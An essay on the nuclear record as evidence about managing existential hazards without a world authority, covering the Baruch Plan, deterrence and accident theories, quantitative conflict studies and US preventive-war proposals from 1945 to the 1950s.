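# What the Nuclear Record Shows about Managing Existential Hazards without a World Authority

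## The question, and why no world authority controls nuclear weapons

The United States built the first nuclear weapons during the Second World War and dropped two on Japan, at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, in August 1945. Nobody has used one in war since. The number of states that own them has risen from one to nine, and no higher authority could disarm all nine. This is the fullest record there is of independent states handling a technology that could kill a large part of humanity. Some people think it shows that separate governments, each looking after its own survival, can contain a catastrophic technology. Others think those governments have been lucky, and that eighty years without a disaster tell us little about the next eighty.

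*Decentralized management* means control of a dangerous technology by several independent states, with no authority able to overrule them all. A *central authority* is any body able to stop every state from building or using the technology, whether it is a world government, an agency, an alliance or a single dominant state. Management of nuclear weapons has been decentralized throughout their history, so the nuclear record includes no period under a central authority for comparison.

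People who appeal to the record also tend to conflate three things that have not happened. First, no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. Second, there has never been a nuclear war, if that means hostile use of nuclear weapons between nuclear-armed states (those that possess such weapons, whether or not a treaty recognizes them as nuclear powers). The 1945 attacks do not count because Japan had no nuclear weapons. Third, humanity has not suffered an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse that permanently destroys most of its potential.

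Non-use of nuclear weapons, the absence of nuclear war and the absence of existential catastrophe are different outcomes. A nuclear attack on a country without nuclear weapons would end non-use without starting a nuclear war. Two states with small arsenals could fight a nuclear war that killed millions but left humanity's long-run prospects intact. The absence of an existential catastrophe is therefore weak evidence of good management, because the world could have fought a nuclear war or two and still avoided one. Non-use is a stricter standard. It is also harder to explain, because nuclear-armed states have held back even in wars against enemies that could not have retaliated in kind.

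### Why the material is the hard part

In a fission weapon, a neutron splits a heavy nucleus, which releases energy and more neutrons, and those neutrons split further nuclei. With enough of the right substance, packed closely enough, this chain reaction grows into an explosion within about a millionth of a second. The substance is called *fissile material*, and in practice it is either plutonium or uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235. Uranium-235 makes up less than one per cent of the uranium in the ground. Plutonium forms inside a nuclear reactor when the common kind of uranium absorbs neutrons.

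Making either is the hard step. To enrich uranium, a state has to sort atoms that are chemically identical and differ only slightly in mass. To get plutonium, it has to run a reactor and then extract the metal from intensely radioactive fuel. The best early account of what this meant for policy is Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. They described the wartime enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, as huge and said they used enormous amounts of power. They added, correctly, that no law of nature required this. Later plants, which use centrifuges, need far less space and electricity. They also identified a bottleneck that has lasted, which is that uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium, a similar metal, can be turned into bomb material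 only with a fair amount of uranium to start with, so anyone who controlled the world's uranium would control the bomb.

A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, uses a fission explosion to heat and compress forms of hydrogen until their nuclei fuse, which releases much more energy. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons, the energy of 15,000 tons of TNT. The first full-scale thermonuclear test, by the United States in November 1952, yielded about 10 megatons, roughly 700 times as much. Pure fission bombs have a practical limit of some hundreds of kilotons because too much fissile material in one place starts to react too early, a problem fusion fuel does not have. Most warheads in the large arsenals today are thermonuclear, typically with yields from about a hundred to several hundred kilotons. They still need fissile material for the first stage, so the bottleneck applies to them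 too.

### The plan for an international owner

In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that no country could keep a monopoly of the atomic bomb and that there was no adequate military defence against it. In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls. To work out an American position, the Secretary of State appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee then appointed a panel of five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency. The other members were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos during the war, and three industrial executives.

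Like most people, Barnard and colleagues began with the idea of banning the weapon and sending inspectors to enforce the ban. After seven weeks they concluded unanimously that this would not work. They argued that most of the steps toward a power station are also steps toward a bomb, so an inspector in a lawful plant has to judge what the operator intends. The inspector also has to know the technology at least as well as an operator who may be hiding his discoveries. They cited an estimate that a single enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Good scientists would not want the job. Each government would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to start a secret programme.

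Their remedy was to change what counted as a violation. An international agency, the Atomic Development Authority, would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium and carry out every "dangerous" activity itself. An activity was dangerous if it solved, or could with small alterations solve, one of the problems of making a bomb: getting the raw materials, producing fissile material, or turning that material into a weapon. This covered mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on explosives. Countries could carry out non-dangerous activities under licence, such as using medical tracers and running small research reactors and some power reactors. Once the Authority had its monopoly, a government that opened its own uranium mine would be breaking the rules whatever it planned to do with the ore, so nobody would need to guess at its motives.

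The Authority would not quite have been a central authority in the sense defined above. Barnard and colleagues did not expect it to defend its plants against the host country, and thought any United Nations guard would be little more than a token. Instead, the Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among the nations, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others would have similar ones on theirs. In *The Baruch Plan* (1972), Leneice Wu, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, recounts a case that one of the planners imagined, in which the ruler of "Ruritania" sends soldiers to throw out the Authority's staff and needs about a year to produce a bomb. During that year, the other members go to war with him by conventional means and bomb the plant first. As Wu makes clear, the planners were offering states a warning and leaving the response to them.

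### Baruch's terms and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch thought a warning was not enough. In his speech to the Commission on 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he kept the international owner and added "condign punishments". States would fix penalties in advance for holding a bomb or bomb material, for seizing or obstructing the Authority's plants, and for running dangerous projects without a licence. No state could use a veto to escape them. This last demand challenged a founding rule of the United Nations, which lets each of the five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) block any action to enforce the peace.

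The consultants had left open when the United States would stop making bombs. Baruch proposed that it stop, and dispose of the bombs it had, only after the control system was working and the punishments were in place, but he gave no dates. That July, Truman wrote to him that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm.

Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups had unanimously opposed the penalties before the speech. According to Wu, they thought the idea unworkable, and Lilienthal conceded that his plan gave only a warning but held that nobody could have absolute security. The American government had itself insisted on a veto when the great powers drafted the United Nations Charter a year earlier, because it would not let others order American forces into action. Delegates who applauded Baruch in public called the veto clause "unrealistic" in private,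 according to Time's *International Faces to the Sun*.

Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union on 19 June, proposing the same steps in the opposite order. States would first sign a convention against making or using atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones, which were then all American, within three months. Committees would then work out how to check compliance. He refused any change to the veto. Six weeks later he told a closed meeting that the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, could impose sanctions on violators, and that the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection (reported in the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*). The consultants had also thought inspection inadequate, but had concluded from this that states must hand over more, while Gromyko concluded that states could rely only on cooperation.

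On 30 December 1946, ten of the Commission's twelve members approved a report built on Baruch's principles, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) presents the vote as an American triumph, with the veto on punishment as the only major point still in dispute. Gromyko had conceded that the control agency could settle its daily business by majority vote. But the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. The Security Council sent the matter back to the Commission in March 1947, the Commission reported a stalemate in May 1948, and the talks lapsed in November 1949, after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

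### Why the plan failed

Western accounts usually put Soviet distrust first, and much of that explanation holds up. The Soviet Union was working hard on its own bomb. It could expect to lose votes in any international body, as the ten-to-nothing vote had just shown, and the plan would have put foreigners in charge of its mines and reactors. Soviet papers in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, following the talks closely without necessarily believing that agreement was possible or even desirable. If they did not want an agreement, no American draft would have produced one.

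The American terms gave them reasons, though. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory and give up its programme while the United States still had bombs and no date had been settled for disposing of them. Even after disposing of them, the United States would have kept its trained people and, for some years, most of the plants. Barnard and colleagues had reassured the American public that if the scheme collapsed at any point in the transition, the United States would be in a favourable position. The State Department published that assurance, so Moscow could read it too. Wu says the Americans relied too heavily on a technical plan and paid too little attention to what the Soviet side required. Some later historians doubt that the offer was serious.

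The veto clause, the best known of these terms, probably mattered less than its fame suggests. Gromyko had told the Commission in July that the American proposals were unacceptable both as a whole and in their separate parts, so dropping one clause would hardly have won Soviet agreement. The clause also gained the Americans little. The report the Commission adopted noted that a grave violation might give other states a right of self-defence, and they could use that right without asking the Security Council.

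The claim that verification was impossible is a fair objection to Gromyko's proposal, which would have banned nuclear weapons first and settled how to check the ban later, but it is less convincing against the American plan. A scientific committee of the Commission, with a Soviet member, reported in the autumn of 1946 that it found no basis in the available facts for supposing that effective control was technologically unfeasible. The Soviet member called the findings hypothetical because they rested on incomplete information, mostly from the United States. Checking was also easier then than it has been since, because only one country had built bombs and no other country had a hidden stockpile to account for. The obstacle was access to the Soviet Union, a closed country, and only Stalin's government could have granted it.

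The order of steps was therefore the most likely obstacle, at least if both sides were willing to make a deal. Either the Americans would have had to disarm in return for a promise, or the Soviets would have had to submit to control while the Americans were still armed. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* adds that Washington saw Soviet troops as a threat to eastern Europe and was quickly demobilizing its own army, which made giving up the bomb first even less attractive. A trusted enforcer could have protected whichever side moved first, but the two sides were still trying to create one. A few people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, concluded that the United States should impose a world authority by threatening war.

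The episode is one unusual case bearing on the larger question. It shows how hard it is for two rivals to build a central authority when one already has the weapon and the other expects to have it soon, but not how such an authority would have performed. It also isn't evidence that governments always dismiss such ideas. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the years 1944 to 1951, found that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. That finding should be discounted somewhat, because endorsing a scheme carries little risk when its main opponent seems sure to block it.

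### A world with some structure

Nuclear weapons still came under some control without a world authority. For the next four decades, most of them belonged to two blocs, each with a leading power that kept the decision to use them largely in its own hands. Alliances gave many countries that could have built a bomb a reason not to. The United Nations dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952, and in 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the agency as much weaker than the body proposed in 1946. Its inspectors check that civil plants do not feed weapons programmes, and they now do this mostly under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency owns no mines, runs no enrichment plants and cannot disarm anyone.

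So the record since 1945 is a test of partial coordination among a few states, two of them far stronger than the rest. A world of thirty nuclear-armed states with no alliances or inspectors might have fared much worse, and the record cannot rule that out.

Several kinds of evidence bear on how well the partial arrangement has worked. One can compare the predictions of theories of deterrence and of accidents with what governments did in crises, in false alarms, and over decades of arms racing and arms control. Statisticians and forecasters have also tried to estimate a yearly risk from the same history, though eighty years is a short period for estimating the risk of a rare event.

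## What deterrence theory and accident theory predict

The usual explanation for the absence of nuclear war is *deterrence*, preventing an attack by threatening retaliation that would harm the attacker more than the attack would benefit it. Sociologists who study accidents reply that deterrence works only while the weapons do what leaders intend, and that complicated systems sometimes don't. Other scholars credit a moral rule against using nuclear weapons, or think the great powers would have stayed at peace without them. These views imply different histories since 1945, so the historical record can partly test them.

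### Why a second strike makes attack irrational

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, distinguished defence, which persuades an enemy that an attack will fail, from deterrence, which threatens to punish an attack that the state may be unable to stop. To carry out that threat, the state needs a *second-strike force*: weapons that would survive a first attack and could be used to retaliate.

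Suppose a state has 200 warheads and an attacker expects to destroy 95 per cent of them, leaving ten, enough to destroy ten cities. Even if the attacker thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that the victim will fire them, its expected loss is two cities, and hardly any territorial gain is worth that. But if the attacker expects to destroy all 200, its expected loss is zero. When both sides' weapons are that vulnerable, each has a reason to strike first, if only because it fears the other will. Deterrence theory's prediction of peace therefore depends on weapons that can survive an attack, and a state can have nuclear weapons for years before it has any that can.

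Waltz gave several more reasons why nuclear states would be cautious. Governments blunder into wars when they expect to suffer little, as Britain and France did in the Crimea in 1854, and no government would expect that of a nuclear war. A state that can retaliate doesn't need extra territory as a buffer, which removes an old motive for conquest. Rivals can also judge each other's strength more easily, because missiles aren't used against each other. The British battleship *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete in 1906, but a new missile doesn't make the other side's old ones less deadly. He concluded that the slow spread of nuclear weapons would probably make the world more peaceful, and expected ten, twelve or eighteen states to have them someday.

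The world has only nine nuclear-armed states, fewer than Waltz envisaged, so his boldest prediction remains largely untested. He also credited the peace to two causes, nuclear weapons and the division of the world between two superpowers. The second ended with the Soviet Union in 1991, and the great powers have still not fought each other, which is some evidence that the weapons mattered more. The behaviour of governments fits his theory less well. If a modest second-strike force is enough to deter an attack, states that have one should feel little need to build more. Yet *Just Like Yesterday* (2023) notes a 2022 Pentagon estimate that China would probably have about 1,500 warheads by 2035. Perhaps Chinese leaders doubt that a smaller force would survive a first strike, or want more from nuclear weapons than safety from attack.

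### Weapons that must always work and never go off by mistake

The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the main theory of accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow argued that in systems that are both *complex* and *tightly coupled*, small faults will sooner or later combine into a large failure, however careful the staff are. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, leaving little time to stop and think. Extra safety devices help less than one might hope, because they add parts that can interact.

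In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used American nuclear forces to compare Perrow's theory with the more hopeful view that an organization can run a dangerous technology safely if it trains hard, duplicates its safeguards and learns from mistakes. These forces should have been a good case for the hopeful view, since they had money, discipline and decades of practice. But Sagan found many *near misses*, incidents that could have led to nuclear use or an unintended nuclear explosion but did not. He also found that commanders often had reasons to play down these incidents, which made learning harder.

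Nuclear forces have a further problem, which the political scientist Peter Feaver named the always/never dilemma. The weapons must always be ready when leaders order their use, and must never go off otherwise. *A Double-Edged Sword* (Sanaei, 2021) describes how states choose between these requirements. A government may let officers launch on their own authority if it fears losing its leaders in a first attack, but will insist on express civilian permission if it fears its own officers. Good radar and communications make the choice easier but don't remove it. High alert and delegated authority make retaliation more certain, as deterrence requires, but also make an unauthorized or mistaken launch more likely.

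In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a later book with the same title as Waltz's paper, Waltz and Sagan debated whether new nuclear states would manage this. Sagan doubted that military organizations would reliably build forces that could survive an attack, or that they would resist the appeal of *preventive war*, a war started to keep a rival from growing stronger. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate unfair, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. That is a good reason to take Sagan's warning seriously, but it doesn't make the warning more likely to come true. A prediction that something will eventually go wrong is also hard to refute, because no number of quiet years can disprove it.

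Waltz expected that if deterrence failed, "a few judiciously delivered warheads" would shock both sides into stopping, according to The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critical review. This is untested and is the least reassuring part of his case. His side has a fair point about Sagan's evidence, which comes mostly from a huge arsenal on high alert. A small force that stores its warheads away from its missiles is simpler and has more slack, so by Perrow's own reasoning it should fail less often.

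### A taboo, or no effect at all

Fear of nuclear retaliation cannot easily explain why, since 1945, states with nuclear weapons have not used them against enemies without them. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald argued that a norm developed in this period as leaders came to see using the bomb as wrong, and not only as against their interests. Each year of non-use strengthens the norm. Other possible explanations include a shortage of suitable targets, reluctance to set a precedent, and fear of the enemy's nuclear-armed ally. All of these explanations predict non-use, so the evidence to distinguish them has to come from what leaders said to each other in private. A taboo also does not protect against an unintended launch.

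John Mueller went further in "The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons" (1988). He argued that the memory of the Second World War and the prospect of another were frightening enough to deter both superpowers without nuclear weapons, and that neither wanted to fight a world war to get more than it already had. He compared nuclear war to jumping from a fiftieth-floor window and conventional world war to jumping from the fifth floor. The higher jump is worse, but few people who like being alive will try either. An obvious objection is that the First World War was also terrible, yet a second followed within 21 years. Mueller answers that the second would not have started without Hitler.

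Mueller's view has some support, since many countries without nuclear weapons have also been at peace. *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (2014) reaches a related conclusion from a mathematical model, in which nuclear weapons cannot account for stable alliances without trade or something like it. If Mueller is right, the long peace is poor evidence for deterrence, and the world has run the risk of accidents for very little benefit.

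### Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance"

Once two states both have second-strike forces, a deliberate nuclear attack by either is close to suicide, so a threat to launch one over anything less than national survival is hard to believe. In Texas National Security Review's *Understanding Schellings Nuclear Paradigms with Francis J. Gavin* (2026), the historian Francis Gavin describes this as the dilemma of an incredibly powerful weapon whose use would reflect failure. In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling proposed that a state could get around this problem by taking steps after which a nuclear war might begin without anyone deciding to begin it.

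Suppose two nuclear-armed states dispute an island. Holding it is worth 30 units to the defender and 10 to the challenger, and each would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war.

1. The defender threatens to launch its missiles if the challenger lands troops. Carrying out the threat would cost 1,000 to save 30, so the challenger ignores it.
2. The defender sends warships into the strait instead. A collision, a misread order or a panicky captain could now start a fight that neither government can stop. Say the chance that this ends in nuclear war is 2 per cent, an expected cost of 20 to each side.
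3. The challenger would be risking 20 to gain 10 at most, so it should withdraw. The defender is risking 20 to keep 30, so it can afford to stay.
4. If the challenger wants the island more than anyone thought, it can raise the risk further. The most the defender would accept is about 3 per cent. At a value of 10, the challenger's limit is about 1 per cent. The side with the lower limit gives way first.

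The threat works only if the 2 per cent risk is real. If both governments had perfect control of their forces, the warships would add no nuclear danger and the challenger could ignore them too. Better safeguards therefore weaken this kind of threat, and a government that relies on it has a reason to tolerate some risk. When both sides judge each other correctly, one backs down early and little happens. But they sometimes misjudge each other, and 20 confrontations carried through at a 2 per cent risk each would carry about a one in three chance of at least one nuclear war.

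Peter Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (*International Organization*, 2025) models how this risk depends on the length of a conventional war. At any moment, the war may end in a nuclear exchange, which occurs at rate *n*, or in a conventional victory, which occurs at rate α/[*p*(1−*p*)]. Here *p* is the defender's chance of winning and α sets how fast wars end. Wars between evenly matched sides last longest. The chance that the war turns nuclear is *n* divided by the sum of the two rates. If *n* is 0.01 a month and α is 0.25, an even war (*p* = 0.5) has just under a 1 per cent chance of turning nuclear. A lopsided war (*p* = 0.9) has about a 0.36 per cent chance, because it ends sooner.

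Nuclear risk may therefore push states towards quick, overwhelming force. Schram interprets the Soviet repression of Hungary in 1956 and India's actions in Kashmir in 2019 this way. Earlier theorists would have expected restraint in both cases. He also found that a higher *n* does not always help the defender, because it frightens both sides, and a defender that looks unwilling to fight may need more conventional troops to be believed. In some conditions, making escalation more likely makes deterrence fail more often. The model's main weakness is its assumption that long wars are the dangerous ones. A short, massive attack on command posts might be worse, but Schram leaves that case to later research.

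Sanaei tested a similar idea on disputes after the Second World War. States whose arsenals seemed more likely to get out of control were targeted less often, but were also less willing to respond when challenged. Both results fit Schelling's mechanism, but the support is modest because nobody can directly observe how likely an arsenal is to get out of control. Sanaei had to construct a measure from an index and a statistical estimate.

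### Tests on pairs of states

Other political scientists have looked for the effects of nuclear weapons by counting conflicts. They usually count them for each pair of states in each year, and compare pairs in which both, one or neither has nuclear weapons. They look for peace between nuclear-armed states and for the *stability–instability paradox*, Glenn Snyder's 1965 idea that two states that feel safe from nuclear war will take more risks in smaller fights.

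Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that when both states had nuclear weapons, the odds of war fell steeply but lower-level risk-taking increased. When only one state had them, disputes and war became more likely. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, disputed this. Earlier work implied that pairs of nuclear states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. Bell and Miller (2013) re-ran the study with its author's data and code and traced an overestimate of several millionfold to a computational error. Using methods they considered more suitable, including accounting for earlier conflict, they found that nuclear pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars, nor more or less likely to clash at low levels. Pairs with one nuclear-armed state had more low-level conflict but no more war.

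"Not significantly less likely" is a weak finding here, because the data are so thin. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, give the numbers for 1954 to 2010:

| Nuclear-armed states in the pair | Pairs | Years of data, all pairs together | Average conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |
| One | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
| Both | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |

If ordinary pairs of states fought one war every 5,000 pair-years, we would expect about 0.2 wars in 1,115 pair-years. The 1999 Kargil War between India and Pakistan, which passed the usual threshold of 1,000 battle deaths, can therefore change the result by itself. So few cases are compatible with either a large protective effect or none.

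The higher average for nuclear pairs doesn't show that nuclear weapons cause conflict either. Five pairs, led by India and Pakistan, account for roughly 85 per cent of the total, and 25 of the 44 nuclear pairs had no conflict. Countries that are already enemies have more reason to build nuclear weapons, and the comparison group is full of pairs, such as Tanzania and Turkey, that had nothing to fight about.

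Bailo and Goldsmith tried to fix this with *synthetic control*, combining other pairs of states into an artificial pair that resembled the real one before both its states had the bomb, and then comparing the two afterwards. Of three rivalries (India–Pakistan, China–India and North Korea–United States), only one showed the extra conventional conflict that the paradox implies. Suh (2022), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, re-analysed Bell and Miller's data, allowing more for differences between pairs. The finding that nuclear-armed states start more disputes became less certain, but these states were less likely to be targets. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, studied all international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that opponents of nuclear-armed states held back from violence, although nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred.

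There is reasonable evidence that nuclear weapons protect their owners from some attacks, but much less on whether they prevent war between two nuclear-armed states. Some of the conflict between such states may also have shifted to indirect fighting. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were significantly more likely to fight indirectly, a kind of conflict earlier datasets had left out.

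Historical documents do not settle the matter either. Bailo and Goldsmith point to two specialists who disagree about why India showed restraint in the Kargil War. One attributes it to India's concern for world opinion and the other to Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

### What the record could settle

| View | Evidence that would favour it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Leaders hold back, and cite retaliation as the reason | States with secure second-strike forces choose to fight major wars with each other |
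| Accidents | Serious failures recur even in well-run forces, especially on high alert | Long periods of high alert pass with few failures, and fixes last |
| Taboo | Leaders refuse on principle to use the bomb on enemies that cannot retaliate | They refuse only for lack of targets or fear of the consequences |
| Irrelevance | Leaders dread conventional war just as much | Leaders who would accept a conventional war draw back because of the bomb |

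Deterrence theory and accident theory can both be right, because deterrence theory is mainly about deliberate wars and accident theory is mainly about unintended ones. A history with many near misses and no nuclear war is compatible with both.

Neither theory gives a rate of failure. Perrow's claim that serious accidents are inevitable in such systems would hold whether one started a nuclear war every 50 years or every 5,000. No one has measured Schram's *n*. Gavin writes in H-Diplo/ISSF's *ISSF Forum 21* (2019) that it is nearly impossible to make definite statements about an event that never happened. He may be too pessimistic about causes, since leaders left records of why they held back. The records from before 1949 are especially useful because only the United States had the bomb then, so fear of nuclear retaliation cannot explain why it did not attack.

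## Proposals for preventive war, 1945 to the 1960s

From 1945 to 1949 the United States could have attacked the Soviet Union without fear of a nuclear reply. A surprising number of people, some in high office, thought it should attack or at least threaten to. Such an attack would have been a preventive war, since no Soviet attack was imminent. In a *pre-emptive attack*, by contrast, a government strikes because it believes the other side is about to. A successful preventive war might have ended decentralized management of nuclear weapons at the outset, so the reasons the United States refused one help explain why several states have these weapons today.

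### The argument and its variants

Each step of the argument for preventive war looked reasonable at the time. The American nuclear monopoly would end within a few years. A third world war seemed likely, because the two sides were hostile, the talks on the Baruch Plan were getting nowhere, and the great powers had already fought two world wars in a generation. A war in which both sides had hundreds of bombs would kill far more people than one in which only one side had any. People who thought war was coming anyway could therefore conclude that waiting would make it worse, even if they did not like war.

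People used this reasoning to support quite different policies. The mildest was an ultimatum requiring the Soviet Union to join a world government or accept international control of atomic energy, or else face war. Others wanted to strike the plants where a rival was making its first bombs. The most extreme proposal was a general war to destroy the Soviet regime. An ultimatum leads to few deaths if the other side gives in. A strike on plants only delays a bomb unless the attacker is willing to repeat it. A general war requires an army that can defeat the other country and occupy it.

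### Russell's ultimatum

Bertrand Russell is the best-known advocate, and people have often misreported his position. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, reviewed more than a dozen of his public statements from 1945 to 1948 and found no call for an unprovoked attack. In a private letter of September 1945, Russell wrote that an American war on Russia could save the world, but that he "should not dream of advocating" it. He did advocate threatening war, proposing in December 1947 that a powerful alliance tell the Soviet Union to join it or face war. He said he was inclined to think the Russians would acquiesce.

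He lost that confidence in 1948, after the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia. In March he gave no opinion on whether the Russians would comply. In May he wrote to Walter Marseille that communism "must be wiped out" and that he did not think the Russians would yield without war. He also predicted that the Soviet army would overrun western Europe, but still thought the war worth fighting. In November, answering a question after a talk at Westminster School in London, he listed three possibilities if Soviet policy did not change: war before Russia had the bomb, war afterwards, or submission. Newspapers reported that he wanted war at once, which he denied.

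In 1953 Russell called the story that he had supported preventive war "a Communist invention". Marseille published the letter a year later. In a BBC interview in 1959, Russell said the charge was entirely true and that he did not repent of it, and in his autobiography he blamed his earlier denials on a bad memory. Perkins argues that the denials were more accurate than the confession, and I think the documents support him.

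Bertrand Russell never urged an immediate attack, and in 1951 he openly admitted that he had favoured threatening war. But his autobiography described the letter to Marseille as proposing a threat he had expected to work, when he had written in the letter that he expected it to fail.

Perkins argues that Russell's expectation matters morally, because someone who expects a threat to succeed is not choosing war. This is partly fair, but Russell himself told the BBC that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". An ultimatum with a one-in-three chance of refusal carries a one-in-three chance of war. Russell also had little reason for his early optimism, since the Soviet Union had already rejected the Baruch Plan while only the United States had the bomb.

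### Soldiers, a mathematician and a president

General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, made the plainest case for attacking a new nuclear arsenal. In a memorandum of January 1946, he wrote that a "truly realistic" United States would not let any power outside its firm allies make or possess atomic weapons. If such a country began to make them, he wrote, the United States would destroy its capacity to do so before it became a threat. Groves did not expect his government to adopt this policy.

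A version of the idea reached the White House. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) describes a board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini, in the Pacific. In December 1947 the board reported that Americans should revise their "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression", so that their forces could strike before an enemy did significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, agreed that President Truman should consider this and bracketed the relevant paragraphs for him. Truman did not adopt the proposal. It blurred the line between prevention and pre-emption, because an enemy "preparing" to attack might be fuelling its bombers or only building a factory.

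Major General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, argued in a survey of wartime bombing that an enemy commits an overt act of war when it builds a force intended for America's eventual destruction. By that definition, striking first against almost any hostile state that is arming counts as self-defence.

Two officials spoke publicly in favor of preventive war in the summer of 1950, soon after the Korean War began. In August the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said in Boston that the country should be willing to go as far as "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The State Department disowned the speech. Truman rebuked Matthews but kept him until the following July, then made him ambassador to Ireland. Time's *Background For War* (1950) quotes the other official, Anderson of the air force, on what he could do if given the order: "I can break up Russia's five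 A-bomb nests in a week." The air force's chief of staff removed Anderson from his post, and he retired at the end of the year.

The most famous remark in favor of preventive war is attributed to John von Neumann, a mathematician who worked on the bomb and helped found game theory. He supposedly said that if you proposed bombing the Soviets tomorrow, he would ask why not today, and if you proposed five o'clock today, he would ask why not one. The journalist Clay Blair reported this in *Life* in February 1957, just after von Neumann's death, and dated it to 1950. The remark fits von Neumann's politics, since he had told a Senate committee that he was violently anti-communist, but a quip that someone else published seven years later is poor evidence of a considered proposal.

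President Eisenhower's memorandum of 8 September 1953 to his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, is especially important because Eisenhower could have ordered a preventive war. The Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device the month before, and he feared that the cost of staying ahead indefinitely would drive the United States into war or dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, Americans would have to consider whether "our duty to future generations" required them to start a war at the most favourable moment. He raised this possibility privately and conditionally, and did not turn it into a plan. In August 1954 he told reporters that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed a preventive war.

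These statements were part of a wider debate. "War for Peace" (1990), by the historians Russell Buhite and Christopher Hamel, traces the question of an American preventive war through the decade after 1945. Marc Trachtenberg's "A 'Wasting Asset'" (1988–89), which covers 1949 to 1954, shows how much worry about the shrinking American lead affected the strategic thinking even of officials who never proposed starting a war.

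### Why Washington refused

The United States had about 50 bombs in the middle of 1948. It stored them in parts, and a team needed about two days to assemble one. Trojan, the war plan adopted around the end of that year, called for 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The stockpile passed that number by the middle of 1949, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August. For most of its nuclear monopoly, the United States had too few bombs to carry out the plan. Trojan was based on the assumption that Soviet aggression had forced the war on the United States, although Perkins describes it as a plan for a surprise attack.

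Trojan might not have won the war even if every bomb had arrived. The Secretary of Defense had asked what the opening attack would achieve, and six officers under General Hubert Harmon answered in May 1949. Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949), in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort Resulting from the Strategic Air Offensive*, assumed complete success in delivering the bombs. They estimated that the attack would:

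- cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, though not permanently
- kill up to 2.7 million people and injure another 4 million, in cities with 28 million inhabitants
- fail to make the Soviet government surrender, and make most of its people more willing to fight
- leave Soviet forces able to advance quickly into parts of western Europe and the Middle East, though shortages of fuel would weaken them later

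The committee's report undermined the hope of a short war, but it did not argue against the bomb. The committee thought the advantages of using the bomb early in a war would be "transcending" and wanted the means to deliver as many bombs as possible. The Joint Chiefs accepted most of the committee's conclusions but thought nobody could make firm predictions about morale. The report came too late to explain why the United States had held back between 1945 and 1948.

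Throughout this period, the Soviet army could threaten to seize Western Europe if the United States attacked. Time magazine wrote in 1950 that holding Western Europe would be worth more to the Russians than everything the Americans could destroy in Russia by atomic bombing. The Soviet army therefore gave Moscow a deterrent before it had a bomb, so American restraint in those years is not clear evidence of a nuclear taboo. That restraint fits at least as well with Mueller's view that conventional war was frightening enough to deter.

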